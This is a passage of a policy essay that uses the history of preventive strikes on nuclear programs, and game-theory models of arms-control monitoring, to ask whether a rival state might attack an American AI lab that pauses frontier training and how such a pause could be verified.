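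William Perry, the defense secretary, had the Pentagon prepare a strike. He and Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary, later wrote that they were confident the strike would destroy the reactor without releasing radiation. They worried more about war. Reiter quotes General Gary Luck, the American commander in Korea, as warning that if the United States tried to repeat Osirak, the North Koreans "will be coming south". In May, military planners told President Clinton to expect about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days of a war.

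On June 16, while Clinton and his advisers were discussing reinforcements for South Korea, former president Jimmy Carter called from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung, North Korea's leader, was willing to freeze the program. The United States and North Korea signed an agreement in October. North Korea was much closer to a weapon than Iraq or Syria had been when Israel attacked them, yet the United States did not attack, because a war would have been too destructive and a settlement was available.

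### The Soviet Union, 1945 to 1949

American officials disagreed widely about when the Soviet Union would get the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought it might take 20 years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the project's leading scientific administrators, had suggested three or four years. From 1946 the intelligence agencies expected a Soviet bomb in the early 1950s, and by 1948 the CIA considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most likely.

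The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the test on September 3. On September 20, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The analysts had little information from inside the Soviet Union, underestimated its supply of uranium and did not know how much Soviet spies had learned about the American design.

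HuffPost's *The Bombing of Osirak* names Winston Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell among those who urged military action to stop the Soviet nuclear program. It also quotes George Lincoln, an American Army planner, who thought a first blow might be desirable but was "not politically feasible under our system".

It is hard to say how much the bad estimates mattered. If Washington had known in early 1949 that a test was months away, the case for a strike would have been more urgent, but the political objection would have remained, and the Air Force would still have struggled to find the right targets. The episode shows that a program can be very close to completion without creating any pressure to attack it, because a rival must first believe that little time is left.

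### Which deadline mattered

If closeness to a weapon decided when states attack, North Korea would have been the likeliest target and Iraq one of the least likely.

| Program | Distance from a weapon | What was about to change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Years | The reactor would start within weeks or months | Israel bombed it |
| Syria, 2007 | Probably more than a year | The reactor would start within weeks or months | Israel bombed it |
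| North Korea, 1994 | It may have had one or two bombs | It could soon extract and hide more plutonium | The United States prepared a strike, then negotiated |
| Soviet Union, 1949 | Weeks, unknown to Washington | It would soon test its first bomb | No attack |

The timing makes more sense if states acted because an attack would soon become harder. This explains both Israeli strikes. It also explains the North Korean crisis, which had lasted more than a year before North Korea's unloading of reactor fuel prompted serious planning for war. It even fits the sabotage in France, where Israel was about to lose easy access to the reactor core.

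A government has a sensible reason to wait until such a point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would do the government 10 units of harm whenever it came, and that each year there is a 20 percent chance that the program collapses or diplomacy ends it. If the government waits four years, there is only a 41 percent chance that it will still need to attack, so the expected harm falls from 10 to about 4. Waiting is worthwhile as long as an attack would work just as well later, so it stops being worthwhile when the reactor is about to start or the plutonium is about to disappear, even if the bomb itself is still far off. This reasoning is close to that of the watching state in Bas and Coe's model, which puts off an attack until it has to choose.

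Four cases cannot establish a rule. Israel carried out both strikes, and after 1981 it had a declared policy of keeping nuclear weapons from its enemies. Both targets were reactors, which have an unusually clear starting date. A uranium enrichment plant can expand gradually for years, with no particular day on which bombing it becomes unacceptable. A deadline alone was also not enough to produce an attack, since the United States faced one in North Korea and still judged the likely consequences of a strike too severe.

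For a lab that pauses, how close it is to a decisive capability may therefore matter less than whether its rival thinks the last chance to attack is approaching. A pause would normally delay that point, but would hasten it if the lab used the time to move its models out of reach or if the rival learned that a restart was imminent.

### What the strikes achieved

For years, American and Israeli officials treated the attack on Osirak as a clear success. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said it had delayed Iraq's nuclear program by as much as 15 years. Many people credited the attack with ensuring that Iraq had no nuclear bomb when the United States went to war with it in 1991.

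Reiter argues that the strike did little or nothing to delay an Iraqi bomb. The reactor was a poor source of plutonium. Inspectors and French technicians would probably have caught any attempt to misuse it, and France could then have cut off the fuel. France was also planning to switch to a fuel that was less useful for weapons. Even on generous assumptions about the reactor, Iraq would still have had no working bomb in 1991, because its scientists hadn't solved basic problems of weapon design, such as the explosive lenses that compress the core.

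Iraq's response strengthens the case against the strike. Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, imprisoned since 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* gives a smaller figure, a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the main research site. Some of this growth might have happened anyway, since Reiter says the Iranian revolution had already increased Iraq's interest in a bomb.

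Iraq also learned to hide its program. It stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins while work went on elsewhere. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught Iraq to disperse its plants, mask their heat and put up walls that would blow away in an explosion and leave the rest of the building standing. Iraq switched from plutonium to enriched uranium, which it could make without a large reactor. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and plans for 1,000 more. Jafar expected Iraq to have enough material for one bomb by 1993 or 1994.

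Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack set off a covert weapons program where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The new program was grossly inefficient, yet within a decade it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear capability. According to Fields, she described Iraq's work before 1981 as "both directionless and disorganized".

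Braut-Hegghammer and Reiter disagree about what Israel's strike interrupted. Reiter writes that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979. That claim comes from the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist. Reiter acknowledges that other Iraqi insiders and a former weapons inspector have attacked Hamza's reliability. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that there was no real weapons program, the danger was less advanced than Israel believed, and the strike helped to create a more serious one.

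The best argument for Israel's strike on Iraq's reactor is that Iraq had no bomb ten years later. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense of the strike Reiter examines, argued that losing the reactor pushed Iraq into enrichment, which it didn't master in time. Reiter replies that the reactor would not have supplied the plutonium anyway. Neither can know what would have happened without the strike. The strike's reputation also depends partly on Saddam's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, which Israel didn't control and which led to the war and inspections that ended Iraq's secret program.

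Syria, by contrast, cleared the site, put up another building and, as far as anyone has shown, never built a second reactor. It had relied on North Korea for the design and much of the expertise, and it had few nuclear scientists of its own to start again with. The civil war that began in 2011 then gave it other concerns. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* similarly says that a limited strike may halt a program for a while, but that a state with advanced nuclear skills may respond by trying harder. It also warns that a strike can drive a program underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

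An American AI lab is much more like Iraq's nuclear program, with its growing body of scientists, than Syria's, which relied on foreign help to build its reactor. The lab's researchers know how to train the next model, and the US government could pay them to do it in secret. Chinese leaders who studied Osirak would have reason to expect that a strike would turn a paused company into a national project they could no longer monitor. That should discourage an attack, but in 2007 Israeli leaders could draw on the lesson of Iraq and still judged that delaying Syria's program was worth the risk.

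### What would count as near in AI

AI development has no equivalent to a reactor's start date, which outsiders can often anticipate. A lab may begin several large training runs in a year, and it keeps improving a model after the main run ends. Bombing a working data center also would not release radiation, as bombing a working reactor could, so a rival need not hurry to attack before the data center is switched on. If fear of radiation helped bring forward the attacks on Iraq and Syria, a rival without that fear could wait longer.

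A rival might instead watch for the point when an attack could no longer stop the lab. The lab might reach it by training a decisive system and copying the weights to protected sites, or by building AI good enough at cyber defense to keep saboteurs out. Neither event would be easy to see. To judge how close either event was, a rival would need to know how fast the lab was improving its models, and much of the evidence on that comes from the labs themselves.

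The fullest outside study of one lab appeared in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR reviewed internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

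The estimate is very uncertain. Depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and it fell to 1.4 times when the team included models from other labs. Suppose a lab would have needed two years at its old pace to reach some dangerous capability. It would need about 22 months at 1.1 times that pace, but only about 8 months at 2.9 times. That difference would matter to a government deciding whether it still had time for diplomacy.

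The public also saw only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the team had found most informative, on the grounds that the material "could accelerate other AI developers". The details that would best show a rival how near the lab was would also help the rival catch up.

Readers disagreed about what the published part meant. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that public models alone left room to argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he wrote that data from internal models ruled this out and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

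The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, accepts that progress has accelerated but doubts that AI assistance caused it. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's pace didn't roughly double until late 2025. Anthropic may simply have adopted the same technique later. If so, progress might settle at its new rate, whereas a speed-up caused by AI doing the research could keep growing. Both explanations fit much of the same public data, but they would leave a worried rival with very different amounts of time.

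METR also reviewed the risk report Anthropic published in August. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The reviewers could not settle whether the models had crossed it, even with access to private data.

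OpenAI released a different kind of evidence on November 22. Before developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason, they train it to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts. It is the average of −log p over a sample of text, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. "Perplexity" expresses the same result as a number of equally likely options, so a perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two such options.

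OpenAI measured these scores on a sample of its own code and published them for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

An outsider relying on that record could still have misjudged OpenAI badly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time through the later stages of training, which this kind of loss does not capture. A rival watching only the loss would have been complacent through 2025 and alarmed in 2026. Mowshowitz also mentions, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the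 bend in the curve could be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it.

The bend may also have a less dramatic cause. LessWrong commenter gw recalled in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those years, so a burst of progress would be unsurprising once it solved the problem. This explanation relies largely on public information, so a careful foreign analyst could have guessed at some of it months before OpenAI published anything, but could not have measured it.

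The measurement became public nine months after the acceleration began. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki admitted that publishing it gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but said the need for shared safety measures outweighed that concern. Anthropic then published its own curve on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) noted that labs rarely share such data. A lab that wants to show it has slowed down could publish a flat curve, but rivals would have to trust that the lab had included its best model.

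A government whose spies had penetrated a lab might see its internal scores as soon as the lab's own staff did. But METR's team had the lab's cooperation, and its estimate still spanned a wide range. CNAS, which expects that the arrival of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable", urges the American government to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems. The American government evidently cannot yet count on being able to do this, and the Chinese government may be in a similar position.

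Without a clear deadline, a rival may keep putting off an attack while it waits for better information. It may also treat any dramatic announcement as the deadline. A pause would be one of the few events in AI with a definite date. If the lab also announced a restart date, its rival would have a deadline much like the start-up date at Osirak. Making the restart depend on safety tests would avoid setting that date, but the rival would then have to guess when the lab was likely to pass them.

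## What happened to nuclear programs that had already stopped

In 1981 and 2007, Israel bombed reactors before they could reach a stage it feared. A real halt removes that deadline, but it protects a program only if the potential attacker knows about the halt and believes it will last. Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb by 1943, and Iraq had stopped by 2003, but their enemies attacked anyway, at least partly to prevent one. South Africa and Libya also stopped, but they let inspectors check, and nobody later attacked either country over nuclear weapons.

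### Germany, 1942 to 1945

Early in 1942 the German army decided that atomic research would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. In June the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who concluded that a bomb was years away. Speer kept paying for work on a reactor, but Germany never built the factories needed to make a bomb.

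The reactor work still required heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons enough for ordinary uranium to sustain a chain reaction. Such a reactor would also make plutonium. Europe's main source of heavy water was a plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway. Hydro's *The Heroes of Telemark*, a history by the company that owned the plant, describes German demands for more output. The British and American governments knew that two German physicists were working on fission, and assumed that heavy water was connected to Hitler's threats of a secret weapon. According to Archaeology's *The Secrets of Sabotage*, the Allies thought Heisenberg would soon have all he needed to fuel his reactor, and that Germany would then be well on its way to a bomb.

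In November 1942, British soldiers tried to reach Vemork by glider. The gliders crashed, and the Germans executed the survivors. On the night of February 27, 1943, nine Norwegian commandos climbed a gorge and blew up the heavy-water equipment. According to the Nuclear Museum, they did not know why the target mattered. German troops burned and plundered the surrounding district while searching for the saboteurs. The CIA's *The Vemork Action* reports that residents got no official explanation until after Japan's defeat.

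The Germans soon repaired the plant. On November 16 the United States sent 388 bombers, which killed Norwegian civilians but barely damaged the equipment. Germany then gave up on Vemork and tried to ship the remaining heavy water home. On February 20, 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it across a lake, and 14 Norwegian passengers died.

The Alsos mission, an American intelligence unit, followed the advancing armies in search of German atomic research and found that the program the Allies had been attacking was small. In November 1944, nine months after the ferry sank, its scientists read papers that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left in Strasbourg. The papers showed that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. In April 1945 the team found Heisenberg's last reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. It had never sustained a chain reaction. Some British intelligence officers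 had suspected by early 1944 that Germany was not close to a bomb, but General Groves was unwilling to rely on their judgment.

The raids probably slowed a German reactor experiment. By the time of the February 1943 attack, Germany was no longer racing, and the first American reactor had started working two months earlier, in December 1942. Popular accounts still give the raids more credit. Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* states that the February attack put German scientists months behind and let the United States overtake them.

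But nobody in London could have known that, and the attacks were reasonable on the evidence available. In the invented example of the watcher, an attack is worthwhile when s × q × L is greater than c, what the watcher stands to lose by attacking. Britain and the United States were already at war with Germany, so attacking Vemork added almost no risk of retaliation. If c is 1, L is 1,000 and an attack has an even chance of working, the watcher attacks whenever it thinks the program has more than a 1-in-500 chance of succeeding. Germany wasn't trying to reassure the Allies, and no pause could have brought their estimate down that far.

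Germany's remaining work also looked much like the work it had given up. Heavy water was the part of the program the Allies could see, and Germany kept ordering it. A paused lab would have a similar problem if it kept its data centers busy serving customers or running safety experiments, because its electricity use would hardly change.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Iraq's halt is a closer parallel because outsiders were trying to verify it. After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction (WMD), which are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and its longer-range missiles. Economic sanctions would stay until it complied. The IAEA oversaw nuclear disarmament, and a new body called UNSCOM oversaw the rest.

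Saddam Hussein at first hoped to hide as much as possible. When the inspections proved tougher than he expected, he had large numbers of undeclared weapons secretly destroyed in the summer of 1991. His officials kept poor records and invited no witnesses, so Iraq could not later prove what it had done. One of Saddam's advisers came to think the decision to destroy the weapons secretly had hurt Iraq as badly as invading Kuwait.

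The Iraq Survey Group, which the Pentagon and the CIA set up after the 2003 invasion, searched the country until September 2004. Its final report, known as the Duelfer Report after the group's leader, Charles Duelfer, concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear program in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it. *Regime Strategic Intent*, the report's account of the regime's aims, concluded that he still wanted to rebuild his arsenal once the sanctions were gone. He had no written plan, but his lieutenants understood the goal from their long association with him and from his occasional remarks.

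Iraq also kept some of the means to rebuild. By 2003 it could probably have produced large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months, and a nerve agent within about two years if it could import the ingredients. It might have restarted a simple biological program in weeks or months. Its nuclear skills had decayed the most, even though the government kept former weapons scientists in related jobs and gave them raises to keep them from leaving. A lab that paused training but kept its researchers would be in roughly the same position, except that its best model would still be intact when the pause ended.

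Iraq also did not stop all its weapons work at once. It worked on biological weapons until the mid-1990s and denied having made them. In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, the son-in-law who had run Saddam's weapons programs, fled to Jordan. Iraq had to assume that he would tell the inspectors everything, so it admitted far more than it had before, which also proved that it had been lying for four years.

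### Why Washington did not believe it

American intelligence agencies reported in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that these conclusions rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden the scale of its nuclear program before 1991, so analysts who had missed it then were not surprised to have no direct evidence later.

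That reasoning is defensible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst initially sees a 50 percent chance of a secret program. If inspectors would find such a program 80 percent of the time, finding nothing should lower the estimate to 17 percent. If the country is good enough at hiding that they would find it only 20 percent of the time, the estimate should fall only to 44 percent. A clean inspection therefore does little to reduce suspicion of a government with a reputation for deception.

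It is harder to explain why Saddam didn't do more to clear himself. The best-known explanation is that he was bluffing. The Duelfer report portrays him as anxious to look strong to Iran, which he considered Iraq's main enemy, and worried that inspectors would expose how weak Iraq had become. He needed to convince the UN that he had disarmed while keeping Iran in doubt, and he never found a way to do both.

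Later scholars, using recordings that American forces captured in Baghdad, have doubted that there was a bluff. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based on those archives, finds no new evidence of one. Iraqi officials seem to have feared that every admission would bring more punishment. In 1991 Hussein Kamil told the scientist preparing Iraq's nuclear declaration, "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already." By that August Saddam was complaining to advisers that he had given the Americans "everything" and received nothing for it.

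The chapter attributes Iraq's behavior largely to a failure of assurance. Threats persuade a government to comply only if it believes that complying will end the punishment. Saddam took the threats seriously but came to think the United States would keep up the sanctions whatever he did. He had good reason to think so by 1998, when the Clinton administration made it known that sanctions would last as long as he ruled. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes a similar trap, in which new disclosures and continued denial both made it less likely that the sanctions would end. Saddam's subordinates made things worse because they feared angering him even when he had authorized them to cooperate.

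The evidence that Saddam feared punishment is stronger than the evidence that he was bluffing. Much of what the Duelfer report says about his motives comes from interviews with officials in American custody who faced possible prosecution, while the tapes record what the leadership said in private at the time. But Saddam might have been both afraid to confess and glad that Iran remained unsure.

Saddam may not have realized how uncertain the Americans were. In an account in the Foreign Service Journal (2010), he knew the state of his own programs and felt that the United States must know it too. A lab's managers, knowing that training had stopped, could make the same mistake and assume that any competent foreign intelligence service knew as well.

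### How far weapons drove the invasion

Better proof of disarmament might not have prevented the Iraq War if the United States invaded mainly for reasons other than Iraqi weapons. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides the scholarship into a security school and a hegemony school. Scholars in the security school think President Bush wanted to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons and from terrorists who might obtain them. Those in the hegemony school think he wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, partly by spreading liberal democracy. Some of them emphasize that a quick victory would warn other hostile governments after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

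A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, argues that Washington's main motive for the war was to prevent Iraq from getting nuclear weapons, which would have caused a large and rapid shift in power. This argument is close to Debs and Monteiro's model of preventive war. By contrast, RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-1*, a discussion among historians, notes that Congress had made regime change official policy through the Iraq Liberation Act of 1998, so the United States wanted Saddam gone well before it went to war over his weapons.

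The last months before the invasion of Iraq suggest that inspections alone could not have stopped it. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after a four-year absence. In early March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that his teams had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. Hans Blix, who led the inspections for other weapons, said he needed months more. The United States invaded on March 20.

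Fear of Iraqi weapons was probably necessary for the war, because it was the U.S. government's main argument to Congress and the public. It was probably not sufficient, since the United States did not invade North Korea, which had a more advanced nuclear program. Verification can remove the fear and make an attack harder to justify to voters and allies, but it cannot do much about a government that has other reasons for wanting to be rid of the other side. If Chinese leaders wanted to weaken American technology in general, proof that one lab had paused would remove a justification for sabotage, but they would still want to weaken American technology.

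### South Africa and Libya

During the 1980s South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and began work on a seventh. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered his officials to dismantle them. They finished in 1991, and South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that July. De Klerk first publicly disclosed the weapons in March 1993.

Like Iraq, South Africa destroyed its weapons in secret and destroyed documents. But it kept the operating records of its uranium plant and let IAEA inspectors examine them, interview staff and visit any site they wished. The inspectors found that the amount of highly enriched uranium the plant could have made was consistent with the amount that remained. They also watched workers disable the shafts South Africa had drilled for nuclear tests. The country still had its enriched uranium, an important ingredient for new bombs, but it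 was under inspection.

The inspectors' task was difficult but possible because any uranium a plant had made had to be somewhere, so they could compare the amount made with the amount they found. Inspectors could not account for model weights this way, because a lab can copy them without using anything up.

South Africa's case is good evidence that outsiders can verify a halt after the fact, but much weaker evidence that verification prevents attacks, because no foreign power was preparing to bomb the country's nuclear sites, regardless of inspections. At the time, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola, the Cold War was ending, and de Klerk was negotiating an end to white rule.

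Libya had more dangerous enemies. In March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, Muammar Qaddafi's government opened secret talks with Britain and the United States. In October Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. On December 19 Libya announced it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. American and British experts visited the sites, the IAEA checked Libya's declarations, and the United States flew the most sensitive equipment and documents to Tennessee. Libya was far from a bomb, and many of its centrifuge parts were still in crates.

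Verification satisfied Western governments that Libya's nuclear program was over, and for several years Libya was no longer isolated. In 2011, Qaddafi's forces moved to crush an uprising. The Security Council authorized force to protect civilians, and an air campaign led by the United States, France and Britain, and later by NATO, helped the rebels overthrow him. They killed him that October. North Korea's government called Libya's disarmament a trick to prepare the country for invasion, although the abandoned nuclear program was not the reason for the intervention.

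Inspectors could confirm that Libya had no nuclear program, but they could not make foreign governments leave Qaddafi in power. North Korea thought Libya had given up its main protection, but the United States would still have its own, a nuclear arsenal, if an American lab paused. Libya's fate matters more to a weaker state asked to join a pause. Its leaders might wonder what would protect them after they had dismantled their most promising source of power.

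### When proof helps the attacker

The contrast between Iraq and South Africa makes openness look like the obvious policy. Coe and Vaynman explain why governments so often refuse it. They ask why states keep spending heavily on weapons when they could save money by agreeing on limits. The usual answer is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. But a state can remove that fear by letting the other side inspect it, so Coe and Vaynman ask why states don't allow inspections.

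They conclude that a deal can work only if monitoring reveals enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information to attack. An inspector who confirms that a military base contains no banned weapons also learns the layout of the base. If the access needed to convince the other side would also tempt it to attack, no deal can work.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state that agrees not to arm can invest in secret anyway. It keeps its promise only if

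δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, τ is the chance that monitors detect that work, and k is its cost. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than if it were caught and punished. S is the surplus from the deal, which is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war. It is also the most the monitor can offer as a reward. δ is still the weight on the next period. The left-hand side is the reward the cheater expects to lose, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat.

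Suppose δ is 0.9, S is 20, G is 50 and k is 1, all invented numbers. If secret work has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, monitors need only about a 10 percent chance of detecting it. If its chance of success is 20 percent, they need about 31 percent, and if it is 40 percent, they need about 91 percent. Programs closer to finishing therefore need closer monitoring, so a lab that pauses a few weeks short of a decisive capability would have to accept far more monitoring than one that stopped two years earlier.

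The need for security limits that openness. Suppose the rival needs at least a 60 percent chance of detecting secret work, but any access that gives it more than a 40 percent chance would also reveal enough to make an attack attractive. Then no level of access is acceptable to both sides. If better procedures raised the limit to 75 percent, both sides could accept access that gives the rival a 60 to 75 percent chance of detection.

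Coe and Vaynman conclude from this that if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and however fast the cheater could arm. The two states could increase monitoring until secret work was certain to be caught. Debs and Monteiro treat uncertainty about a rival's program as the source of the danger, but in Coe and Vaynman's view states could remove that uncertainty if the monitoring state could promise not to exploit what it saw. In the earlier models, the commitment problem is instead whether the rising power can promise restraint.

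### The Iraqi evidence

Iraq fits the theory closely. While inspectors searched for weapons, the United States was covertly helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

The places inspectors most needed to see were also where Saddam was most vulnerable. His many palaces were large enough to hide a weapons program, but he lived in them, and a tour would have revealed how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was in charge of both hiding the weapons programs and protecting Saddam. To confirm that it was no longer hiding weapons programs, inspectors would have had to question the people who kept him alive.

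Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved these sites. In recorded meetings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide. A few intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam was worried about his own safety, but their view did not prevail.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this conflict between proof and safety, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and the war would not have happened. They note that the Iraq Survey Group later settled the question at modest cost, even during an insurgency. That comparison is not quite fair, because the group worked in a country the American army had conquered, and no government would grant such access in peacetime.

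Their conclusion also assumes that the United States would have rewarded a fully transparent Iraq. The reward for compliance matters as much as the monitoring in the inequality. If the chance of success were 20 percent and the other numbers stayed the same, a state that received only a quarter of the surplus from the monitor would have a reason to cheat even if detection were certain. Saddam had concluded by the late 1990s that there would be no reward. If he was right, palace inspections could have proved his innocence and still not saved his government.

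### Where the trade-off eases

The problem is less severe for some technologies than for others. After the First World War, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open dockyards, so spies and newspapers could count them without inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on military aircraft would have required inspections inside each country. British officials refused inspections because they did not want to reveal that their stocks of war material were dangerously low, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

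Better procedures can also help. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting American and Soviet inspectors visit any missile site at any time. American officials then realized they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into some of the country's most sensitive factories. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, signed in 1987, used a narrower method. A sensor outside a single production plant could detect whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

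Coe and Vaynman suggest three further conditions that should make the trade-off easier to manage:

- A neutral inspector can examine everything and report only whether the state has complied. Both sides have to trust it, and after what happened to UNSCOM, a suspicious government would have reason not to.
- Improved sensors, such as spy satellites, let a rival check from a distance. The first American and Soviet limits on long-range missiles became possible once satellites could count silos.
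- Open societies are easier to watch without special access. A free press and private ownership also mean that inspectors are less likely to stumble on a government's secrets.

An American lab would benefit from the last of these, since it is a private company in a country where journalists report on its data centers. But its most valuable secrets are on the same computers that outsiders would have to examine to confirm it had stopped. In the missile case, negotiators found a way to check one fact about an object without learning anything else about it. Checks on an AI pause would have to do something similar.

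An appendix by Coe and Vaynman extends the model to two states that can both arm, and the main results hold. This matters for AI because if China promised to pause in return, it would have to open its own labs to a country that it suspects of wanting to find and disable them.

### How far the comparison goes

After Germany and Iraq were defeated, the victors captured their archives and questioned their scientists, which is how historians know that both countries' programs had already stopped. Such evidence is unusual, and it favors cases that ended in disaster. Sweden abandoned its nuclear weapons program around 1970. Argentina and Brazil gave up their rival programs and in 1991 agreed to inspect each other. Nobody attacked any of the three, and few people outside the field remember their programs. A fair count of halted programs would include them, and attacks would then look much rarer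 than Vemork and Baghdad suggest.

Such a count would still reveal little about what protected those countries, because most of them had no enemy that was seriously considering an attack. Anyone making it would also have to decide how to classify mixed cases such as Iran. American intelligence judged that Iran stopped designing weapons in 2003, but the country continued to enrich uranium.

The two attacks on stopped programs also took place in unusual circumstances. The raids on Vemork were a small part of a world war. Iraq had lost a war to the same enemy 12 years before the 2003 invasion, and American and British aircraft had patrolled its skies ever since. In both cases the attackers were already using force against the country and expected to win. A Chinese government deciding whether to attack a paused American lab would be starting a war with a nuclear power, and would need to be much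 surer than the Allies were in 1943 that there was still a program to stop.

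## Iran: attacked while stopping short of a bomb

American intelligence agencies judged that Iran stopped designing nuclear weapons in 2003 but kept learning to enrich the uranium they need. By 2025 it could have produced enough for a bomb within weeks. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that June and went to war with it again in February 2026. Of the nuclear cases, Iran's is the most similar to a lab that pauses before its final training run but keeps everything it would need to start that run.

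### Enrichment, weaponization and breakout

Building a uranium bomb takes two kinds of work. *Enrichment* raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, power reactors mostly use 3 to 5 percent, and bomb designers want about 90 percent. *Weaponization* turns the enriched material into a working device, with a metal core, explosives to compress it and a trigger.

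Most of the enrichment work comes early, which isn't obvious from the percentages. About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. A plant has to remove about 844 of the other 993 atoms to reach 4.5 percent, and about 988 to reach 60 percent. Going from 60 to 90 percent means removing only four more.

*Breakout time* is how long a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. It leaves out weaponization, which could add months or more than a year. A rough calculation for a single group of 174 centrifuges shows how much breakout time depends on the starting material. It assumes that a bomb needs 25 kilograms of 90 percent uranium and that each centrifuge does five separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, a year. It ignores the time needed to rearrange the centrifuges.

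| Starting material | Work still to do | Time for 174 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | About 4,800 units | 5.5 years |
| 4.5 percent uranium | About 1,000 units | 14 months |
| 60 percent uranium | About 56 units | 3 to 4 weeks |

A *threshold state* is one that could build a nuclear weapon quickly but has stopped short of doing so. Iran became one by stockpiling enriched uranium, without any known return to weapons design.

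### A halt that took four years to notice

In August 2002 an Iranian dissident group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections, which it allowed for about two years. Around the same time it quietly stopped work on weapons design. Iran has always said its program is peaceful, so it could not take credit for stopping without admitting to the weapons work.

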